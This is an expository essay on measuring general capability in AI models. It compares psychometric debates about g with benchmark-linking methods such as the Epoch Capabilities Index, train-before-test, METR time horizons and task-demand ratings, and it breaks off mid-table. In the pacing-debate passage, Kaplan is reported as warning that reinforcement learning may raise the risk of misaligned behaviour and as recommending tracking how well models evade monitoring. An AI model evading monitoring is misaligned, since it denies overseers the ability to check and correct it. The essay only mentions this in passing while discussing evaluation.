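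The theory is still incomplete. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021), Conway, Kovacs and colleagues admit that the original version treated the executive system as a black box. They also reanalysed three datasets and got results that differed from their simulation, a discrepancy they attribute largely to the methods of the earlier studies. In a published reply, *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies* (2016), a defender of *g* argues that the theory strengthens the case for *g*. If the executive processes turned out to be few and closely correlated, the two views would indeed differ little.

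### Evidence for a single cause in people

Supporters of a single cause point out that *g* usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in varied sets of tests, and that different sets give nearly the same factor if they are varied enough. They add that *g* predicts school results, job performance, income and longevity. But the total of many elements, as in Thomson's model, would produce the same findings, and Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical demonstration that no statistical analysis of the scores can distinguish that model from a general factor.

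A physical property that corresponds to *g* would be stronger evidence. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, one of the leading defenders of *g*, proposed that it reflects the speed of mental operations, which would affect every ability at once. He did not think of *g* as an ability that people use to solve problems. Kovacs and Conway think that speed explains at most part of *g*, and that the condition of the brain's white matter, a more recent candidate, explains only about 10% of the variance in *g*. Geneticists have not traced intelligence to a single gene either, although many genes could still act through one property of the brain.

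Brain injuries are harder to reconcile with a single ability. Some damage a person's spatial abilities and spare the verbal ones, and others do the reverse, which should not happen if people use the same ability for both. A defender of *g* can reply that the injury affected a more specific ability. Jensen and Hans Eysenck used this evidence against Thomson, arguing that damage to randomly shared elements should impair most abilities a little. The injuries therefore fit best with partly separate abilities that share some processes, as in process overlap theory.

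Changes in test scores between generations are also hard to explain by a single underlying ability. Scores on some reasoning tests rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only two or three points in half a century. An increase in a single ability should have raised all of these scores in proportion to their loadings. Some defenders of *g* reply that the gains were in specific abilities and left *g* unchanged, but this is disputed.

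None of this rules out a single cause, but the evidence for one is weaker than the strength of the correlations suggests. Kovacs and Conway (2019) say the general factor creates an "illusion of explanation", because it sounds psychological but is only statistical. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) argue in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that if mutualism is right, *g* is an index with no causal role, and looking for it in the brain or the genes is useless.

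### Deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham raises the same question about AI in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He imagines two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that developers have to improve separately, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all.

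Differences in developers' budgets alone could produce a general factor in the contingent world. Even if training a model to write code did nothing for its translation, and vice versa, the two scores would still correlate if developers with bigger budgets did more of both kinds of training.

Some AI systems have been narrow and others more general. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word in fairly unselected web text and soon beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

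Burnham takes "Claudiness", the pattern of strengths that sets Anthropic's models apart, as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. However, Claudiness measures a model's strengths relative to its overall level, so training on coding may have improved mathematics too, but by less. The evidence also comes from models such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, which newer models have overtaken.

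Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if one kind of training improved everything. But they might buy it for one industry and find that it helps with others. Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not trained on, to see whether the scores still follow general capability. However, outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual.

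The answer affects what to expect from future models. In the deep world, progress on today's benchmarks should carry over to tasks that nobody has worked on. In the contingent world, capabilities may continue to improve broadly, but only while developers keep paying for each improvement.

### Data, scale and tuning

A budget affects performance through more specific causes, each of which could be mistaken for a single ability. For example, larger models trained with more computation tend to do better at most tasks. But in Kearns's data, model size explained only part of the correlation between subtasks.

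Training data could have a similar effect. Web text includes arithmetic, translation and computer code, so a developer who collects more of it, or filters out more low-quality text, may improve a model's performance on all three. The data must differ between developers to have this effect, because a cause that all models share might raise all their scores but couldn't explain why some models do better than others on every type of task.

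Developers can also tune a model to many benchmarks at once. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks some of the training documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trains a simple classifier to recognise the most similar 10%, and uses it to filter the remaining documents. A developer who did this for ten benchmarks could improve on all ten, even if the benchmarks had nothing else in common. If rival developers filtered less carefully, the ten scores would correlate across models.

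### Training every model before the test

Correlations cannot separate these causes, so researchers have to intervene, for example by giving all models the same preparation before comparing them. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed train-before-test because a model may do well on a benchmark simply by being familiar with that kind of question. They fine-tuned every model, training it further on a benchmark's example questions and correct answers, and then tested it. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, report that in this work and a later study by Zhang and colleagues, model rankings on different benchmarks agreed more closely after such preparation. The apparent lead of newer models over older ones also disappeared.

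The results depend on the choice of training examples. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by more than 16% depending on the source of the examples. They developed a version that needs almost no examples. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model first practises on one question with a known answer, then works through the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers. It attempts each question several times, and its most common answer is treated as correct.

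Wang and Heckel tried this on openly available models with three sets of mathematics questions. GSM8K and MathQA ranked the models quite differently before the training and much more similarly afterwards. The rankings from GSM8K and a variant of it agreed both before and after. To check that the models were not just adapting to particular questions, the researchers trained them on half of another benchmark and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

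These results count against the idea that the general factor arises mainly because some developers prepared their models more thoroughly for all the benchmarks. If it did, giving every model the same preparation should have made the rankings agree less. They agreed more, so uneven preparation had been hiding some of the agreement. The remaining agreement still may not come from a single ability, because larger models may learn more from the same practice. Wang and Heckel's rankings also come only from mathematics, so they don't show whether rankings in mathematics and translation would come to agree.

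Wang and Heckel also compared a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other teams had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions had an average advantage of 27.07% in the published results, but this almost disappeared after every model went through the new training. Wang and Heckel suggest that much of the advantage came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

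The base model may instead have caught up by learning to reason better, since the new procedure is itself training in mathematics. But the model saw only one correct answer, so it had little opportunity to learn new facts or methods from outside. The comparison at least shows that a base model can gain most of the advantage from so little data. Models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept their lead, so some kinds of fine-tuning seem to add more than familiarity.

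### Transfer from one domain to another

Deep and contingent worlds differ most clearly in transfer, which is how much training in one domain improves performance in others. Epoch AI treats the extent of transfer as an open question, and the available evidence is mixed.

The success of early language models is the best evidence for broad transfer, since nobody trained them separately for each language task. But web text contains examples of many tasks, including translations, summaries, and questions with answers, so some of what looks like transfer may be the result of incidental training on those tasks.

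Other results suggest transfer has limits. Inkling 2 Small, for example, was good at ARC's grid puzzles but not at its unfamiliar games. The leading models did well on both, but their developers may have trained them for both.

Developers could measure transfer directly by training one copy of a model on coding alone and comparing it with an untouched copy on every other benchmark. A gain in mathematics might come from better reasoning, or only from following instructions about the answer format more reliably. Preparing both copies for each test, as in train-before-test, would help to separate these explanations. If the gain remained and also appeared in subjects unlike coding, it would be good evidence that the training had improved something general.

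### Realists and pluralists

Researchers often disagree about what the same scores mean. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace this disagreement to two conceptions of intelligence. They define a realist as someone who holds that one universal process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. A pluralist denies all three claims. When models improve steadily across many tasks as they grow, a realist sees progress towards general intelligence, while a pluralist may see only that developers have become better at optimising for their own benchmarks.

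One example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking how far and in which directions it has walked. This works well in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist can say that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a route, by different methods. A pluralist replies that "planning a route" is a human description, and that the ant's problem depends on its body and surroundings.

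Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem for the pluralist: if intelligence is whatever lets a creature succeed in its own environment, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. The ant is also less of a problem for AI evaluation than it looks, because a buyer who needs translations can compare two models at translation without deciding whether they solve the problem in the same way.

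Oldenburg and colleagues note that the definition of realism combines two separable ideas, that intelligence is real and that there is only one kind. In process overlap theory, verbal and spatial abilities are real but *g* is an index calculated from them, so the theory is realist about several abilities but not about a general one. Dhar and colleagues' formal version of realism, which uses a list of $k$ numbers, allows this position. Researchers can also mix the two views, for example if they believe in one universal process but test each domain separately because no good universal test exists yet.

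Someone can also rank models without being a realist. Oldenburg and colleagues treat benchmarks that combine many domains into one score as a sign of realist assumptions, but a company that averages coding and translation scores may just want a model that does both.

### Whether parsimony removes the need for an ability

Parsimony, the preference for simpler explanations, supports Dhar and colleagues when the aim is only to report the average $E_G$. Evaluators can calculate this average without assuming a latent ability, and assuming one would add nothing to the result.

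Parsimony is a stronger reason to summarize the scores with one factor than to conclude that one factor causes them to correlate. Twelve benchmarks have 66 pairwise correlations, and a one-factor model, if it fits, describes them all with 12 loadings. Kovacs and Conway reject a single general ability, but they accept that it is a parsimonious interpretation if the correlations are the only evidence. Tredoux makes a similar point against Thomson, asking why anyone should prefer many small hidden causes to one large one.

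So parsimony can oppose or support a latent ability, depending on whether we count hidden causes or the parameters needed to describe the data. Sometimes it favours neither side. Van der Maas and colleagues show that when all skills help one another equally, mutualism predicts exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings, and uses the same number of parameters.

The two explanations still imply different results if someone improves one skill and leaves everything else alone. Choosing the simpler one before running that experiment would mean guessing its result. The difference matters little to an evaluator who only wants predictions, but a developer deciding whether to train for one skill or twenty needs to know which explanation is right.

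## Comparing models after the tasks have changed

An evaluator who replaces a saturated test with a harder one can no longer compare new models with old ones by their scores. The old models may have results only on tests that are trivial for any current model, and the new ones only on tests that are far too hard for the old ones. Running the old models on the new test doesn't always help. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

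### Linking tests through shared models

Linking places results from different tests on one scale, usually with the help of models that took both tests. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | not tested |
| R | 88% | 50% |
| S | not tested | 73% |

P scored 73% on the old test and S scored 73% on the new one. Only R took both. R scored 38 points lower on the new test, but adding 38 points to S's score doesn't correct for the difference, because it would predict an impossible 111% on the old test.

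An item response curve avoids this because it flattens near 0% and 100%. If both tests' curves have a slope of 1, a score depends only on the model's ability minus the test's difficulty. If we set the old test's difficulty at 0, P's score of 73% on it implies an ability of 1, and R's score of 88% implies an ability of 2. R got half of the new test right, so that test's difficulty equals R's ability, 2. S scored 73% on the new test, so its ability is 1 unit above the test's difficulty, at 3. S is therefore 2 units ahead of P, and we would expect S to score about 95% on the old test and P about 27% on the new one.

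Our estimate of the gap between P and S depends entirely on R. Suppose R had trained on the old test's questions and would have scored 73% without that training. Its true ability would be 1, the new test's difficulty would also be 1, and S's ability would be 2, so S's lead over P would be half what we estimated. Using more linking models reduces such errors if the errors are independent, but it doesn't help much if every model released in the same period had seen the old questions.

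A second linking model can also suggest that the two tests measure different abilities. If model T scores 73% on both tests, its results imply that the tests are equally hard, while R's imply that the new one is 2 units harder. T may be better at whatever the new test added, in which case no single difficulty for the new test would be right, including the average of the two estimates.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

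Epoch AI links dozens of benchmarks at once in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. They predict the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ with

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic curve, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A benchmark has a steep slope if its questions are all about equally hard. The formula is the two-parameter item response model, but Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks, because many developers don't publish answers to individual questions.

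Nobody knows the capabilities or the difficulties in advance, so a program estimates them together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts all of them to reduce the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. From these scores they estimated 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, or roughly one estimate for every five scores. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

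The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 1 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two fixed values are enough to define the scale, just as the freezing and boiling points of water can define degrees Celsius.

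The formula fits fairly well. It explained 71% of the variation in scores on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. The formula was fitted to these same scores, so the figures don't show how well it predicts new ones. Some of the errors fit the "Claudiness" pattern, in which Claude models do better than predicted on coding and worse on images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

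Epoch AI can compare two models that have never taken the same test because the same $C_m$ appears in the formula for every benchmark a model took. The index therefore doesn't need a fixed set of tasks, but it has to assume that one ability affects results on all of them, at least in the sense that results on some benchmarks predict results on others. When they don't, the comparisons are unreliable. For example, if a Claude model's only recent results came from coding benchmarks, its index would probably be too high. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities, and say they chose it for simplicity.

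The index also weights tasks implicitly, although no one picks a $Q$. Benchmarks that separate models more sharply count for more, and Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. A specialised model may get a low index even if it is excellent in its own field. Because the program fits everything jointly, new results can slightly change a model's index even when its own scores stay the same.

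The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores fall on the flat part of the curve, where a wide range of difficulties would fit about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard such benchmarks are. The index's difficulty estimates are therefore least certain for the hardest tests, which future comparisons will rely on.

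### A capability index in the debate on pacing

Developers have started to use such scales in arguments about how fast AI should advance. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a particular milestone.

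Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to do things like write code and solve science problems. To show how much loss misses, Kaplan set it beside Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

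| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 has the higher index. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also differ in index (130, 133 and 140) despite having almost equal loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Kaplan also warned that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

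*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that the AECI follows Epoch AI's method but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the AECI, describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal and public data, so an AECI score is not directly comparable with an ECI score, even though the numbers look alike.

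Kaplan's argument against loss depends only on the order of the models, and o3's lead over GPT-4.5 is large enough that a moderate linking error wouldn't reverse it. However, reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and most benchmarks use such tasks, so the index may overstate how much that training improved models at other tasks.

A limit set at a particular index value would require a much more stable scale. If companies agreed to pause at 160, say, they would have to decide what happens when a refit moves a finished model from 159 to 161. They could freeze the benchmarks and their estimated difficulties, but this would bring back the fixed task set that the index was meant to replace. Kaplan recommends also tracking how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, rather than relying on one number.

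### Adding people to the scale

An extension of the ECI, published in September 2026, added nine groups of people as test-takers, including average humans, skilled generalists, domain experts and committees of experts. A single ability scale couldn't fit the results of both people and AI models. Science and engineering graduates scored 98% on the first ARC-AGI puzzles, while people with or working towards PhDs in other subjects scored 22% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%. The science questions were therefore much harder for people than the puzzles. Many AI models showed the opposite pattern. If a model scores 30% on the puzzles and 80% on the science questions, the first result implies that it has less ability than the graduates, and the second implies that it has more.

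The developers of the extension could fit a single axis only sensibly after leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy. They then gave every test-taker four abilities instead of one. In their formula, the expected score is

$$g_b + (1 - g_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\theta_{mk} - d_b\Big)$$

where $\theta_{mk}$ is test-taker $m$'s level on ability $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much benchmark $b$ depends on that ability, $d_b$ is the difficulty and $g_b$ is the score from guessing. Because the abilities add up, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The developers named each axis after looking at the benchmarks that depended on it most:

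| Axis | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index |
| Legacy question answering | BoolQ, OpenBookQA |

Four axes predicted left-out scores much better than one. The total log score, which is higher when forecasts give more probability to the actual results, rose by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33. Three axes also did better than one but scored 191 lower than four. The comparison covered people as well as machines, and a single axis works worst for people, so the gain for AI models alone may be smaller.

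The extension's weakness is sparse data. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. When the developers fitted four axes without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. They got one consistent set by adding two assumptions (priors). One requires some groups of people to be at least as good as others on every ability, so that a domain expert is never below a skilled generalist. The other favors, but does not require, placing each new release in a model family above the last. Even then, four of the ten runs put the human groups in different places on the agentic axis.

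Some positions therefore depend more on the assumptions than on results. The committee of skilled generalists has only one score, from a test of physical common sense. None of the domain experts' scores come from ARC puzzles, so their lead in fluid intelligence comes largely from the rule that experts can't be worse than generalists. People appear to beat the best models on the legacy axis, but nobody had run that axis's most typical benchmarks on models released after mid-2024.

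In August 2026 the analysis rated the best models about as high as skilled generalists on fluid intelligence. Since then, the best models have come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-2, where the average person scores about 60%. The conflict between results that ruled out a single axis has mostly disappeared for leading models on these puzzles, but it remains in the older results that link them to everyone else.

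### Measurement invariance

A score can mean different things for people and for machines. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in every group tested. For groups of test-takers and a score $X$, it requires

$$P(X \mid \theta, \text{group}) = P(X \mid \theta)$$

Once we know a test-taker's ability $\theta$, knowing whether it is a person or a machine should not help us predict its score. If people and machines of equal ability score differently, the test is a biased measure of that ability that favours one group.

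The failure of the single axis has two possible explanations. People and machines may share several abilities but differ in their strengths, in which case adding axes solves the problem. Or the same test may draw on different abilities in the two groups. A science question, for example, might test reasoning in a chemist but recall in a model that has read most of the chemistry on the internet. The four-axis analysis gives each benchmark the same difficulty and the same four weights for people and models. It therefore assumes invariance, meaning that a benchmark measures the same abilities in both groups, and its better predictions do not prove that assumption.

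This is also the main objection to giving AI systems tests designed for people. As in Chollet's chess example, a model may reach a high score in a different way than a person would, so passing a chemistry exam is weaker evidence that a model can plan an experiment than that a person can. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, PhD chemists scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, but the extension's developers say such results reflect breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

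Human exams can still be useful despite this objection. If an office wants a system that can answer the exam's questions, the score is direct evidence of that ability. Ranking two models on the exam requires invariance between the models, but not between models and people. Invariance between models can also fail, as it did when R had seen the old test's questions and P had not. A claim such as "this model reasons like a graduate student" depends on the strongest assumption, that the same score reflects the same ability in models and people.

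An evaluator can check invariance by matching people and models on their scores on a set of trusted items, then comparing how they do on another item. If people consistently do better on it than matched models, the item works differently for the two groups. The trusted items must also be invariant, and the evaluator has to justify that without relying on this test. The evaluator also needs individual answers, because items that favour people and items that favour models can cancel out in a benchmark average.

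### Rating what each task demands

An evaluator can describe the tasks themselves instead of linking tests through shared models. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to rate questions on 18 scales, covering demands such as logical reasoning, attention and different kinds of knowledge. The model follows a written rubric for each scale, starting at 0 for a question that makes no such demand. A hard logic puzzle might get 4 for reasoning and 0 for knowledge of history.

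The researchers tested 15 language models on questions from 63 tasks. Each model has a profile of 18 abilities, one for each scale. Its ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To compare an old test with a new one, an evaluator only needs to rate the questions on both. No model has to take both tests, and adding an unusual model to the data doesn't change how hard a question is rated.

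Zhou and colleagues also trained programs to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. For models such as GPT-4o, the predictions were right about 88% of the time on new tasks. That figure is hard to judge alone, because if a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. The stronger evidence is that predictions from the ratings were more accurate than predictions made directly from the text of the question, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

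This approach still assumes latent abilities, but it assumes more of them, and the rubrics define them in advance. It also assumes that the 18 scales include whatever makes future tasks hard. A model may fail a long task because it loses track of its earlier work, and ratings that miss this demand would predict success. The scales also depend on consistent rating. If a newer language model applies the rubrics more or less strictly, every question will seem to have become harder or easier.

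### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. It is not the time the model itself spends working. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers time people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, run each AI system on the same tasks, and fit a curve. If $t$ is the human time, the curve is

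$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $\alpha$ reflects how capable the system is and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so $\log_2 t = \alpha/\beta$. For an invented model with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and time in minutes, the horizon is $2^6$, or 64 minutes. The same model's 80% horizon is only about 9 minutes, which matters to anyone who needs reliable work.

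GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the doubling time at seven months since 2019, and perhaps four months in 2024.

The measurements have become less precise as the tasks have become too short for the models. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),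 some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker when a task calls for judgment. METR staff considered none of the evaluations that the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) show in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a time horizon can be defined without assuming a latent ability. The definition needs only a population of tasks, a human time for each, and a success rate that falls as human time rises. A horizon therefore depends on the population of tasks, and METR's is limited to self-contained technical work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a 12-hour horizon in software is weak evidence that a model can do a day's work in a law firm.

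Human time is also only a rough guide to difficulty within software. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also contain errors. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate because METR had no valid timings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. The rate of growth is therefore better established than any single horizon, unless the bias in human times changes with task length.

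When METR hasn't tested a model, some analysts convert its ECI into a time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but extending this relationship to newer models and other work is risky. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares converted 80% horizons with data on how AI performs inside companies, and finds them 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap shows that a horizon measured on one population of tasks may be a poor guide to another. It isn't evidence that METR measured its own tasks badly, because company work is messier than those tasks.

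### What equal steps mean

People use capability scales to say how much better a model is, and often whether progress is speeding up. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that such claims need an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same improvement, and that no measure of AI capability provides one. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

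The scores can't establish this without the formula. Suppose the best model's capability is 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. We could label each capability $C$ with $e^C$ instead, and change the formula to take the logarithm before doing anything else:

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $e^C$ | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| $\ln C$ | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 |

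All three scales can predict the same benchmark scores, but progress is steady on the first, accelerates on the second and slows on the third. Using the logistic formula means choosing the first scale, where equal steps multiply a model's odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor but need not be equal gains in ability. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, where the modelling assumptions also set the size of the intervals, and a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as one from 85 to 100.

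If the pace of progress suddenly doubles on one scale, the rate just after the change is also twice the rate just before it on every smoothly related scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that the growth of the best models' capability rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. A sharp break would be hard to explain by the choice of scale, but a gradual curve could easily come from it, and noisy data don't clearly separate the two. In Ho and colleagues' simulations without any acceleration, their method wrongly detected it 38% of the time on average. Lewis adds that a change in the kinds of benchmark people build could produce apparent acceleration on several measures at once.

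The demand scales have a similar problem. Level 4 requires more than level 3, but a rubric doesn't guarantee that the step between them is as large as the one from 1 to 2. The levels are still enough to predict where a model will fail, because that doesn't require equal steps.

Minutes and hours are real units, so each doubling of the time horizon means twice as much human working time, but it need not be an equal gain for the AI system. Nguyen and Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve than METR's, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 measures they tried. When they plotted the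 latent abilities from their analysis instead of the horizons, the chart was almost identical to METR's original, which suggests that METR's straight-line formula was measuring something closer to latent ability than to human time.

Even a perfect interval scale wouldn't show how much an improvement is worth. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Going from one hour to two would then be the same step on the index as going from eight hours to sixteen, but a company that values AI by the length of job it can hand over would gain one hour from the first step and eight from the second.

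## Whether the three assumptions are independent

Evaluators who stop relying on one fixed test usually start relying on something else. Epoch AI's index replaces the fixed test with a single ability, and ratings of what tasks demand replace it with eighteen. Dhar and colleagues think evaluators need neither a fixed test nor an ability. Their argument has four premises:

1. Tests of intelligence predict poorly how useful a model is.
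2. An evaluator can pursue generality without assuming task-set stability or a latent ability.
3. Evaluation requires generality and doesn't require the other two.
4. Generality is a sufficient basis for evaluation.

### Whether intelligence tests predict usefulness

For the first assumption, Dhar and colleagues plot models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 against their ratings on LMArena. A second plot covers science questions, programming questions and the extraction of names and other details from text. The models that lead on one test often don't lead on another. Dhar and colleagues call the correlation limited but don't calculate it.

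*Watson & Holmes* (2026), which tests models on a detective board game, reports that Arena ratings correlated at 0.51 with ARC-AGI-1 and 0.47 with ARC-AGI-2. If scores are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.5 means that the model with the higher ARC score also has the higher Arena rating in about two out of three pairs. That is better than chance but a poor basis for choosing between two models. The estimates are also rough, because the comparison includes at most 24 models. With 24, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.51 would run from about 0.13 to 0.76.

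Arena may be the unusual test. In the same figures, its correlations with the other four tests averaged 0.56, while those four correlated with one another at 0.75 on average. ARC-AGI-2 correlated at 0.84 with Humanity's Last Exam, although the first consists of coloured grids and the second of academic questions.

Arena-style votes are an imperfect measure of usefulness too. In *RSI Arena* (2026), people compared answers from ten models, and the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes between answers of different lengths. Longer answers may often be better, but reasoning at length and then replying briefly can raise a model's benchmark score and lose it votes. The human ratings still correlated at 0.77 with scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Their correlations with scores on two mathematics competitions were 0.10 and −0.30, neither distinguishable from zero with ten models.

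The choice of models matters as much as the choice of test. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) compared a benchmark of humour with ARC-AGI and found a rank correlation of 0.65. Excluding OpenAI's o-series models, whose ARC scores came from versions tuned for ARC, raised the correlation to 0.94. The reported p-values imply that the first figure is based on nine models and the second on six. Repeating the comparison with today's leading models would show little because, as *PotARCin* (2026) notes, ARC-AGI-1 is nearly saturated.

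In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a reason for caution that doesn't depend on any of these correlations. They argue that IQ-style puzzles at best correlate with a wider set of capacities in humans, which doesn't justify inferring those capacities in a machine. They expect AI to combine superhuman skill with errors that few people would make. Across models, however, puzzle scores do partly predict scores on other tests, as the correlation of 0.84 shows.

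The first premise is therefore partly right. ARC-AGI alone is a weak guide to which model people will prefer, but the same might be true of any single narrow test. This is a reason not to use one test as a measure of overall capability. It has little bearing on whether an evaluator needs to assume a latent ability.

### Three engineers and three sports

Dhar and colleagues support the second premise with a thought experiment in which three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The generality engineer optimises average performance over all three sports. The stability engineer fixes the task set as handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The realism engineer assumes that a latent "athletic intelligence" underlies performance, but no finite $I(M)$ can capture the conflicting demands of the sports. Dhar and colleagues conclude that generality works without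 either of the other assumptions.

To see where this goes wrong, suppose that a robot's weight is all that matters. On a scale where badminton suits a weight of 0, handball 0.5 and polo 1, let the score in each sport be 1 minus the squared distance from the ideal weight. The best weight for handball and badminton together is 0.25, and the best for all three is 0.5:

| Robot | Weight | Badminton | Handball | Polo | Average |
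|---|---|---|---|---|---|
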